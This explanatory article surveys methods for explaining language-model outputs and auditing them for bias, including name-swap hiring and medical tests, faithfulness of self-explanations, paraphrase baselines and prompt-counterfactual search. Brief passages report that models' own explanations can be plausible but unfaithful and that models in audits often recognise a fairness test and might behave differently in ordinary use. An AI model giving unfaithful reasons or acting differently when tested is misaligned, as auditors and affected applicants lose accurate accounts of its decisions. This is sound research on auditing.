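# Explaining Generative AI Outputs and Detecting Bias: Probing, Counterfactual Tests and Source Attribution

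## What it means to explain a generated output and to call it biased

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots, AI search tools and some systems for screening job applicants run on such models. Explaining an output means identifying what produced it, which may be certain words in the request, some computation inside the model, a document the system looked up, or something in the model's training text. The field that studies this is called "explainability" or "interpretability". *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) notes that some researchers use the two words interchangeably and others distinguish them. It separates local explainability, which concerns why a model gave a particular output, from mechanistic interpretability,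 which concerns the model's inner workings.

Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, mentions checking outputs for errors and learning to control them as reasons for wanting explanations. Another is the reach of these systems, since years of slightly biased answers could do a pupil a great deal of harm, even if a single one may do little.

In an invented case, an employer uses a language model to screen applications. The prompt, meaning the text the model receives, contains a job description, a résumé, and an instruction to answer yes or no to an interview and then give reasons. Two applicants, Claire and Thomas, submit résumés that are identical except for the first name. The model answers yes for Thomas and mentions his solid record on projects. It answers no for Claire and gives the reason that she has never managed a team, although Thomas hasn't either.

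Because of how the model generates text, these two answers alone can't show that the name caused the difference, though it may have.

### How a language model writes text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and then revises that list through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes two steps in each layer. An operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms the result. The model adds the output of each step to the existing list. The numbers computed at one layer for one piece of text are the model's activations, which Ferrando and colleagues also call representations. By the end of the prompt, the activations can carry information from every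 line of the résumé, because nothing in the architecture keeps the first name at the top separate from the work history.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the arithmetic that follows. The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. It compares the last activation with a learned list of numbers for each of these tokens, which gives every token *i* a raw score $z_i$. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

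$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

*T* is the temperature, a setting the operator chooses. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across tokens. A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks a token, usually by sampling, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. The decoder appends the chosen token to the text, and the calculation runs again for the next one.

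Suppose that a model reading a résumé gives the token "yes" a score of 2.0, "no" a score of 1.6, and every other token a score low enough to ignore. At a temperature of 1, "yes" has a probability of about 60 percent. At 0.5 it has about 69 percent, and at 2 about 55 percent. Given the same prompt, the model will answer "yes" for this applicant on some runs and "no" on others.

If the name has no influence and Claire and Thomas each have a 60 percent chance of a yes, two independent draws will still disagree 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A single yes for Thomas and no for Claire is therefore weak evidence that the name matters. Stronger evidence has to come from the probabilities themselves, where the operator can see them, or from many repeated runs.

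The sampled word also affects everything generated after it. Once the model has produced the word "no", it predicts the reasons as a continuation of that answer. Hydari and Iqbal give a similar case from customer service, where one different token can change the action from looking up an order to escalating a complaint.

Hosted models can give different outputs for the same prompt even when operators switch sampling off by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the decoder always take the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) both describe this problem. The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of the batch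 can change the order of addition. This usually does no harm, but when two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one the decoder picks. A borderline applicant's result could then depend on which other requests were in the batch.

### What an explanation can be about

People who ask why the model rejected Claire may want different kinds of answers. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort explanation methods by what they trace an output back to: parts of the input, components inside the model, or training data. In each case the method assigns a score to every candidate cause. Zhang and colleagues argue that the techniques are much the same across all three. The simplest technique is to remove something and see what changes. An investigator can delete a word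 from the résumé and rerun the prompt, disable part of a layer, or remove a training example and retrain the model.

Deleting a word takes only one more run of the model, but removing training examples one at a time means a full retraining for each. A complete account of how *n* examples act in combination would involve 2<sup>*n*</sup> subsets of the data. Much of the research on training data consists of ways to estimate these effects without all this retraining.

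All three explanations can be true of the same output. The name "Claire" in the prompt may have lowered the probability of a yes. It may have done so because the model's activations encoded that the applicant was a woman. The model may have linked women with weaker applications because of text in its training data. These are steps in one causal chain, but an investigator who has established the first has not yet established the other two.

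The word "source" can mean a document in the model's prompt or one used to train the model. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches the web or a company's files before the model answers. Schneider describes the usual arrangement, in which a separate program runs the search and adds the retrieved text to the prompt with an instruction to answer from it. A training document has instead changed the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine all its calculations, and the document's text is no longer present when the model writes.

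A document can also support an answer without having helped produce it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a supporting source corroborative and an influential training source contributive. In its running example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. An astronomy page can confirm that figure whether or not the model was trained on the page. Conversely, methods for tracing training influence sometimes pick out texts whose content is unrelated to the answer. A model can also cite a page in its prompt that supports its statement without having used that page to write it. Citation faithfulness refers to whether the model used the page it cites.

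Access limits what an investigator can find out. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) labels each method it surveys as needing either external access, to inputs and outputs, or internal access to the model. This distinction is a useful starting point, but it leaves out access to documents and training data.

| Question | In the résumé case | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the prompt mattered? | Did the first name lower the chance of a yes? | Outputs only, with freedom to edit the prompt and run it again; token probabilities sharpen the answer |
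| What did the model represent internally? | Do the activations carry the applicant's gender, and does the answer depend on it? | Open weights, or the developer's own access |
| Did a retrieved document support or shape the answer? | Did the reasons come from the hiring guidelines that the system fetched? | The retrieved documents; to test their influence, also the ability to remove them and run the prompt again |
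| Which training text influenced the answer? | Where did the model pick up a link between names and suitability? | The training data, and for most methods the weights too |

Claire has almost none of this. She has one output, if the employer shows it to her, and can't rerun the prompt with another name. The employer can rerun it as often as it likes, even when the model is a black box, meaning that the employer can't inspect its internals. If the model has open weights, which anyone can download, an outside researcher can also read its activations. Open weights seldom come with the full training data, so the last row of the table applies mostly to developers and to the few models whose makers have published everything.

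### Faithfulness and plausibility

The screening model's own explanation was that Claire had never managed a team. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often confuse two separate qualities of such explanations, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what actually produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

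Claire's rejection note is highly plausible because it is true, relevant to the job, and typical of what recruiters write. It doesn't explain why she and Thomas got different answers, since he lacks the same experience. It could still be partly faithful as an explanation of her own result, because the missing experience may have lowered the probability of a yes for both of them, with chance producing the different answers. The text of the note isn't enough to determine whether this happened.

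Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausible explanations with faithful ones. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge would trust it without good reason. It follows from their argument that people's ratings of explanations can't test faithfulness. Someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

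An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in the input as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though every highlight would be false as a claim about what the model relied on.

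There is some reason to expect a language model's explanation of its own output to be more plausible than faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls such self-explanations plausible by default, and suggests that training on human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, may work against faithful ones. This seems right as far as it goes, because a rater can judge whether a reason sounds good but can't see whether it was the model's actual reason.

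It also matters whether a model writes its answer or its reasons first. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes systems that predict and then explain from systems that explain and then predict. Our screening model predicts first. It generates the answer from the résumé alone, then generates the reasons from the résumé and the answer. Reasons written after the answer cannot have caused it, although they may still correctly describe what did. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes its steps first and then predicts the answer from text that includes them. The steps can therefore influence the answer, but they aren't guaranteed to, or to mention everything else that influenced it.

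Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a strictly faithful one will probably never be found. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. As of 2026, Sun still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Sun points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests with different assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model.

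### Systematic effects and unfair bias

Suppose the employer runs each résumé a thousand times, and Thomas gets a yes in 600 runs and Claire in 500. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. The name has a systematic effect, meaning that an attribute of the input consistently changes the outputs. Calling an effect systematic makes no judgement about whether it is fair. A systematic effect is unfair bias when the attribute ought not to influence the output. A first name has no bearing on whether someone can do a job, so it is easy to conclude that this effect is unfair bias.

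Writers on the subject often take both steps at once. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, define bias as systematic deviations in a model's responses, representations and reasoning that reflect disparities, stereotypes or inaccuracies in its training data. They also give a formula for fairness. Let *f* be the model, let $X_A$ and $X_B$ be prompts relating to two groups, and let *S* be some way of scoring a response. The model is fair to the two groups, as measured by *S*, if the average scores are equal:

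$$\mathbb{E}[S(f(X_A))] = \mathbb{E}[S(f(X_B))]$$

If *S* is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the screening model averages 0.6 for Thomas and 0.5 for Claire, so it fails. Yang and colleagues say this is only one possible definition, and it has at least two weaknesses. The first is that averages can hide biases that cancel out. A model that favoured men for engineering posts and women for nursing posts by the same margin could pass with equal overall scores while treating individual applicants of both sexes unfairly.

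The second weakness shows up in medicine. A 25-year-old with sudden pain low in the abdomen asks a chatbot about the cause. For a woman, a good answer raises the possibility of an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo implants outside the womb, and suggests a pregnancy test. For a man, it mentions testicular torsion, a twisting of the testicle that needs surgery within hours. Changing one word in the prompt completely and consistently changes the answer. This systematic effect of sex is much larger than the one in the résumé case, but a competent doctor would want it, because giving both patients the same answer would fail at least one of them.

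Under the formula, the good chatbot counts as unfair if *S* records whether the answer suggests a pregnancy test. But equal averages are a reasonable requirement if *S* records whether the answer sends a patient with an emergency to hospital in time. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the moral judgment lies entirely in choosing what to score. That choice has to be based on medicine, employment law or ethics, because it can't be derived from any measurement of the model.

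A medical setting does not excuse every difference between the chatbot's answers to men and women. Suppose it named the right condition for each patient, but told the man to go to hospital at once and the woman to rest and see how she felt in the morning. Her sex was a good reason to consider a different diagnosis, but not to treat an equally dangerous condition as less urgent.

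## Changing one personal detail and comparing the outputs

The employer in the invented case could measure the effect of a first name by running the same résumé under both names. Bertrand and Mullainathan ran a similar test on human employers in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés, randomly assigning each a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh, or a distinctively African American one, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back about 9.7 percent of the résumés with White names and 6.5 percent of those with African American names. A White name increased callbacks about as much as eight more years of experience did.

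The random draw matters because real applicants with different names also differ in ways that researchers can't see. Earlier studies had sent trained actors to interviews, but the actors still differed from one another despite the training, and they knew the purpose of the study. Fictitious résumés avoid both problems. But an employer would notice receiving the same résumé twice under different names, so the researchers had to compare groups of different résumés instead.

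A language model keeps no memory of earlier requests unless the surrounding software supplies it, so a tester can submit both versions of a prompt without the first affecting the answer to the second. The two prompts, which are meant to differ in only one attribute, form a counterfactual pair.

The matching standard of fairness is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if its probability would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. This is a demand about each individual, so it is stricter than equal averages across groups. For a résumé *x* written with attribute *a* and then rewritten with *a′*, testers usually check a simpler condition:

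$$P(\text{yes} \mid x_{a}) = P(\text{yes} \mid x_{a'})$$

Changing only the name isn't equivalent to applying the full definition, which takes account of how Claire's schooling, jobs and career breaks might have been different had she been a man. The name change leaves those details as they are. A model that marks applicants down for career breaks could therefore pass the name test and still put women at a disadvantage.

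### Running a test

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the résumé experiment on fourteen language models. They chose race as the attribute to test and signaled it with first and last names from the lists used in earlier experiments on employers. A tester has to think of the attribute in advance, a limitation that automated searches for biases try to remove. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to offering a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs at temperature zero.

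The gap is the percentage of yes answers for White names minus the percentage for Black names. Pairs with two identical answers contribute nothing to it. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, said yes only to the White candidate in 953 pairs and only to the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, out of 24,024, is a gap of 2.1 percentage points. If names had no effect, the pairs with different answers should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even, where *b* and *c* are the two counts:

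$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time. For GPT-3.5 the value is about 186.

Of the thirteen models released in 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from changes in how developers train models after the first stage, but testing this would require evidence beyond comparing outputs.

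Changing only one detail in a prompt is harder than it looks. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 anonymised résumés. Each pair had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in descriptive wording as well as name, title and pronouns, so that a woman might be "empathetic" and a man "decisive". Five models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek and Llama, estimated salaries in two recruiter roles. The male versions had a higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by about 1 to 3 percent.

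That gap combines the effects of the identity details and the wording of the résumé. The researchers varied the two separately on 300 of the résumés, using four models. The male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in four of eight combinations of model and role, while the male-coded wording raised it in all eight. Where the identity details had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Removing names and pronouns from applications would have left the rest of the gap in place.

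In some languages, changing a person's gender means changing more than one word. Spanish uses *ingeniera* for a female engineer and *ingeniero* for a male one, so a model's choice between the two may reflect only grammatical agreement. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) describes a test that avoids this problem by blanking out both the pronoun and the occupation and having the model choose between two complete, grammatical pairs.

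At a temperature above zero, outputs vary between runs, so the tester needs many for each prompt. In some cases the tester can avoid this by holding the output fixed. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports a test of a reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers gave it the same answer under two prompts that differed in race or gender, so only the prompt could change the score. Scores were about 0.24 higher, on the model's own scale, under the White and male prompts. Answers also scored slightly better under whichever prompt had produced them, and the researchers could separate this effect from that of race or gender only because they had collected answers to both prompts.

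### Flip rate, divergence and direction

The simplest summary of a set of pairs is the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the decision changes after the edit. One weakness is that it ignores direction. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, gave different answers in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs in the hiring experiment, a flip rate of about 15 percent. Its gap was only 3 points because flips in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

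The other weakness is that a flip rate ignores any change too small to reverse the decision. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. If the decision is whichever answer is more probable, it is "yes" both times and the flip rate stays at zero. Yet an employer who samples the model's answers would now reject this applicant 15 times in 100 instead of 5. Even at a temperature of zero, a more borderline applicant could lose the interview because of a shift of the same size.

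Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) registers such shifts. Let *P* and *Q* be the model's probabilities for the possible answers before and after the edit, and let *M* be the average of the two. Then:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

The sums run over the possible answers *k*. The result is 0 if the edit changes nothing and 1 if the two sets of answers don't overlap. For the fall from 0.95 to 0.85, it is about 0.02. In simulations, Yang and colleagues found that divergence reliably detected moderate effects in conditions where the flip rate rarely did. But the calculation needs token probabilities, which the operators of many commercial models don't release, and it suits short, fixed answers better than free text.

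Divergence doesn't show direction either. For that, Yang and colleagues use a signed regression. They score each output by its log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. They then fit

$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in log-odds for text *i*, $d_i$ is +1 if the edit turned a man into a woman and −1 if it turned a woman into a man, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the gender change doesn't explain. The estimate of β is the average shift towards or away from an answer when the person becomes a woman. With equal numbers of edits in each direction, a disturbance that comes from editing the text at all will cancel out, provided it is the same both ways. In the example above, the log-odds of "yes" fall from 2.9 to 1.7, a change of −1.2.

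### Every edit also changes the wording

A model can change its answer after a gender swap for reasons unrelated to gender. Models react to small changes in wording, and changing a patient's gender in a prompt requires changing words. Yang and colleagues describe each edit as a compound treatment, which combines the attribute with the particular words that express it, so a change in the output could come from either.

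They tested this on 919 medical vignettes, short descriptions of a patient followed by a multiple-choice question about the diagnosis. They had already removed questions in which the patient's gender was medically relevant. They swapped every gendered word and recorded how often the answer changed, then did the same after paraphrasing one sentence in each original vignette. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion weights changed its answer in 14.9 percent of cases after the gender swap and in 14.1 percent after the paraphrase. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.27).

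A larger version, with 70 billion weights, changed its answers less often, but slightly more often when the gender changed (7.4 percent) than when only the wording did (6.0 percent, *p* = 0.04). The finding that gender matters no more than wording therefore holds only for the smaller model. Even for the larger model, the 7.4 percent figure alone would greatly overstate the effect of gender.

The comparison is fair only if the paraphrase changes about as much text as the edit being tested. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens changed by a paraphrase from 5 to 60 percent, the flip rate on one medical question rose from 6 to 14 percent. They therefore measured the share of tokens each gender swap changed and had another model, GPT-5.2, write a paraphrase that changed a similar share. In one patient's 58-token message, the swap changed one token, so the paraphrase also changed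 one, describing an ache as "fairly intense" instead of "somewhat intense".

The statistical test then works within each prompt. Let $p_i$ be the original, $p_i'$ the version with the personal detail changed, and $p_i''$ the paraphrase. If *d* is the divergence between the model's answers to two prompts, the quantity of interest is

$$D_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

A paired *t*-test checks whether the average of these differences is further above zero than chance would explain. Pairing helps because the test compares each prompt only with itself, and some prompts are close calls where any edit changes the model's output a lot.

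Yang and colleagues applied this to MedPerturb, a published set of 100 patient descriptions. The original paper concluded that gender and writing style affected models' advice on whether a patient could manage at home, should see a doctor, or needed tests or a specialist. The reanalysis ran 120 tests, covering every combination of four kinds of edit, these three questions, five measures and two Llama 3.1 models. Only 5 were significant after a correction for the number of tests, and none of those concerned gender. All 5 came from the smaller model and concerned "colorful" language, such as added exclamations.

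Running the original prompt again wouldn't have been a sufficient baseline, because repeated runs show only how much the model varies by chance. A paraphrase is needed to show how much it reacts to wording. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated runs of the unedited prompt, but in 12 of those 14 the change was not significantly larger than the change from a paraphrase. The two comparisons used somewhat different statistics, so the change of baseline may not explain the whole drop from 14 to 2.

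The method can detect real gender effects. Yang and colleagues gave two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked which profession each person had. Swapping the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, far more than chance could explain. But the flip rate exceeded the paraphrase rate by less than one percentage point, because the models were usually so certain of the profession that a shift of 0.5 didn't change the answer. The effect was clear and systematic but had little practical consequence for these biographies, though it might matter more for a person whose profession was harder to guess.

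Paraphrase baselines can also lead a tester to dismiss real effects. A paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, which raises the baseline that the personal detail's effect has to exceed. A more serious problem is that most of these tests compare the size of changes and ignore their direction. Suppose paraphrases move a model's answers by large amounts, half up and half down, while changing an applicant's race moves them by the same amount and always up. The two edits would have similar divergence scores, but only the change of race has a systematic effect.

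DiscrimEval is a set of invented decisions about matters such as loans and jobs. Across 70 scenarios, changing a person from white to Black raised the log-odds of a favourable answer from the 70-billion-weight Llama model by an average of 1.0. Yang and colleagues found that none of the 14 demographic changes they tried had an effect distinguishable from that of a paraphrase. However, on this set they ran only tests that ignore the direction of a change, so they may have missed a real effect in favour of Black applicants.

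### Different signals of the same identity

Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that employers might not notice a name or might not associate it with a race. A name can also suggest social class. People who test language models can signal identity in other ways, and their choice of signal affects the results.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares four such cues. The researchers began with 501 questions that a user might ask about health, salary or the law, and expanded them to 14,440 by varying details such as the city. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. They then signalled identity through a first name, a direct statement ("User is a Black male"), an earlier conversation with someone from that group, or, for race only, a translation into African American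 English. A native speaker checked the translations. This produced 14.8 million prompts for three models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

The researchers measured how much each cue changed the answer to each question and correlated these changes across cues. Different lists of Black names had nearly the same effects (a correlation of about 0.99). Names and direct statements agreed fairly well (0.84), while dialect had a correlation of only about 0.49 with the other cues. The changes depended more on the type of cue than on the race it signalled. Black and White versions of the same cue had a correlation of about 0.98, but different cues for the same race averaged only 0.66.

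The choice of cue can reverse a test's verdict. Across three models and three topics, eight of the nine combinations had at least one cue that showed a clear advantage for one group and another that showed a clear advantage for the other. The count was eight for both race and gender. Tonneau and colleagues used the majority verdict across cues as a reference. A tester who relied on a single cue would have disagreed with it 32.4 percent of the time for race and 22.6 percent for gender. Most of the gaps between groups were small, however. Depending on the cue, GPT-5.2's rate of favourable legal answers for Black users ranged from 4 percent below the rate for White users to 2 percent above it.

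This is partly because models often don't detect the signal. When the researchers asked them to guess the user's race from the same prompts, the results were very uneven.

| Cue for a Black user | Llama 3.1 8B guessed "Black" | GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 99% | 99% |
| First name, depending on the list | 5–11% | 9–36% |
| African American English | 15% | 10% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 1% |

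A test based on names may therefore find no racial gap because the model didn't associate the names with a race. Conversely, OLMo 2 never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of either other model, apparently because OLMo 2 was responding to the wording itself. A user who writes in that dialect and gets different advice is still at a disadvantage, whether or not the model has inferred their race.

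Removing names doesn't remove every cue to identity. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés that contained only subtle social and cultural markers. The models ranked eight demographic groups in similar orders, with agreement between 0.42 and 0.73 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Random sensitivity to wording is unlikely to explain this agreement, although the markers may carry information besides identity.

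### What a null result permits

Recent tests often find no significant gap. A null result of this kind might mean that the model treats the groups alike, or that the test was too small to detect the difference. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, therefore report the smallest gap that their test could be expected to find. For *n* pairs whose differences have a standard deviation of *s*, a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting an average gap of

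$$2.80 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If a model's yes-or-no answer changes in a fifth of 30 pairs, equally often in each direction, the smallest detectable gap is about 23 percentage points, so even severe discrimination could go unnoticed. With GPT-3.5's 24,024 hiring pairs, the same formula gives about 0.4 points.

In November 2026, Young and Matthews collected answers from 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to descriptions of patients in pain. They varied the patient's race and sex, either stating them or implying them through a name. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. They also showed that every difference in pain severity ratings was smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. For the decision to give strong opioids, however, they could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points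 in the smaller study. They describe that result as "no detected difference, not proof of none". The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6 percent of one configuration's answers and in 93 percent of another's.

The method behind the pain ratings is an equivalence test. The tester decides in advance how large a gap would matter, then checks whether the data exclude a gap of that size. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used this method in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* to test five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They changed only names, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. When the models ranked job candidates side by side, the data excluded a penalty for Black names as large as the largest penalty an earlier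 study had reported for any group. For lending and medicine, the estimates were too imprecise to exclude a penalty of that size.

They also planted artificial biases in some of the medical rankings to test whether their analysis could detect them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. Without this check, a null result from a faulty analysis would look the same as one from a fair model.

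A null result also applies only to the prompts in the test. The order in which Vohra and Ravikiran listed the candidates affected the rankings at least as much as any demographic difference they measured. When they gave the models otherwise identical candidates with different names and later asked what the request was for, 89 percent of the answers described it as a test of fairness. A model might behave differently in ordinary use. Adding realistic detail to a hiring prompt can bring back a bias that a bare prompt doesn't show.

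Finally, an average gap of zero can hide opposite effects, as with the model that favoured men for engineering posts and women for nursing posts. The average gap in the experiment on human employers also included differences in both directions, with 8.4 percent of employers favouring the White applicants and 3.5 percent favouring the Black ones. Some of these cases may be due to chance, since the résumés sent to each employer weren't identical.

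If a language model approved only the White candidate in 1,000 of the 24,024 hiring pairs and only the Black candidate in another 1,000, the gap would be zero and the flip rate about 8 percent. These flips might be random reactions to wording, or the model might consistently favour White names for some jobs and Black names for others. To find out, the tester can repeat the experiment with new names from the same groups. If the flips are random, advertisements for which the model favoured the White name the first time should be no more likely than others to produce that result again. The tester can also calculate the gap for each occupation. It is best to choose the occupations before looking at the results, because if enough are tested, a few will show a gap by chance.

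## Finding which parts of a prompt produced an output

An investigator can start from one prompt and its outcome and search the prompt for the words that affected the outcome, rather than choosing an attribute to test in advance. Some methods look for the smallest change to the prompt that would have altered the outcome, while others score every word by its influence on it. The two kinds of method can identify different words in the same prompt.

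### From loan decisions to generated text

Researchers first developed counterfactual explanations for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a few categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. A counterfactual explanation of a refusal is a smallest change to the application that would have led to approval, such as asking for $16,000 less. "Smallest" means that no part of the change would have been enough without the rest. A refusal can have several such explanations, since a higher income might also have led to approval.

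Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, describe four difficulties in explaining a language model this way. One is that the model writes a whole document, and almost any edit to the prompt changes it. They therefore ask only whether the output has a particular characteristic, such as toxicity, that a second program can detect. Together, the two work like the bank's classifier, taking a prompt and returning a label or score.

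Methods for classifiers usually treat the input as an unordered set of facts, such as income and age. A prompt has grammar and word order, so the investigator has to decide whether to work with words, sentences or longer passages. The investigator also has to decide what, if anything, should replace the removed text. Deleting a word, covering it and replacing it with a synonym may lead to different explanations. Goethals and colleagues mostly covered words with underscores, which show that something was there.

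The remaining difficulty is that sampling is random. Goethals and colleagues gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. A sentiment classifier rated most, but not all, of the stories as negative. When they removed the word "horrible", the average rating rose above zero, the line between negative and positive, although GPT-2 still produced many negative stories. The word therefore explains why the average was negative. If the aim had been almost no negative stories, removing the word wouldn't have been enough, and there might have been no explanation that met that aim.

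### Searching for a smallest set of words

An explanation must therefore refer to a score calculated from many outputs and to a threshold that the investigator chooses. Let *f* be the score, for instance the share of outputs that are toxic, and let τ be the threshold. For a prompt *S* that scores above τ, a set of words *E* is an explanation if masking it brings the score below τ and masking only part of it doesn't:

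$$f(S \setminus E) < \tau \quad \text{and} \quad f(S \setminus E') \ge \tau \ \text{ for every smaller set } E' \subset E$$

The search algorithm, PCE-1, only needs to run the model, so it works on a black box. It first samples outputs from the full prompt and classifies them. If the score is above the threshold, the algorithm masks each word in turn and samples a new batch of outputs each time. Any word whose absence brings the score below the threshold is an explanation by itself. The algorithm then tries combinations of the remaining words, from smallest to largest. Among combinations of equal size, it starts with the words that lowered the score most when masked alone. Once a combination works, the algorithm skips every larger combination that contains it. In the experiments, the search stopped after five explanations or 60 seconds.

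The number of runs grows quickly with the length of the prompt. With ten samples for each version, a ten-word headline needs 110 outputs for the first pass and up to 450 more to test every pair of words. Testing every pair in a 500-word résumé would take more than 1.2 million outputs. Goethals and colleagues suggest searching by chapter or sentence first, then by word within the sentences that matter. The unit tested can also be a whole document, which is one way to check whether a model used a source it cites.

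### Political leaning, toxicity and sentiment

Goethals and colleagues tried the algorithm on two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. In the first case study, the models wrote news articles from headlines, and a classifier called PoliticalBiasBERT labelled each article left, center or right. The researchers chose headlines that mostly led to right-leaning articles, a decision they call arbitrary. They looked for words that, when masked, brought the number of right-leaning articles below five in ten.

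One headline reported that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had challenged Donald Trump to a debate after a "Democrat plant" accusation. Llama and OLMo each produced right-leaning articles from it in eight of ten runs. For Llama, masking either "RFK" or both "after" and "accusation" reduced the count to three. For OLMo, masking "Trump" reduced it to zero, but masking the word "to" reduced it almost as much, to one.

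"To" has no political content, so the blank itself may have disrupted the headline enough to change the article, and this case study has no paraphrase baseline to rule that out. Ten samples per version is also very few. If a headline leads to a right-leaning article 60 percent of the time and masking a word makes no difference, each masked version still has a 17 percent chance of producing fewer than five right-leaning articles out of ten. A ten-word headline would therefore produce between one and two false explanations on average. Testing each explanation again with new samples would remove most of the false ones.

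Headlines that the search had not used provide better evidence. Goethals and colleagues listed the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to how often they appeared in headlines. They then picked the 100 new headlines containing the most of these words. Of the articles OLMo wrote for these headlines, 49.8 percent were right-leaning, compared with 38.3 percent for 100 random headlines, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (*p* = 0.008). When the researchers replaced the listed words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", the figure fell to 31.4 percent. The subject of the headlines stayed the same, so the wording seems to matter. However, the researchers didn't try replacing other words in the same headlines, so some of the fall may come from rewording in general.

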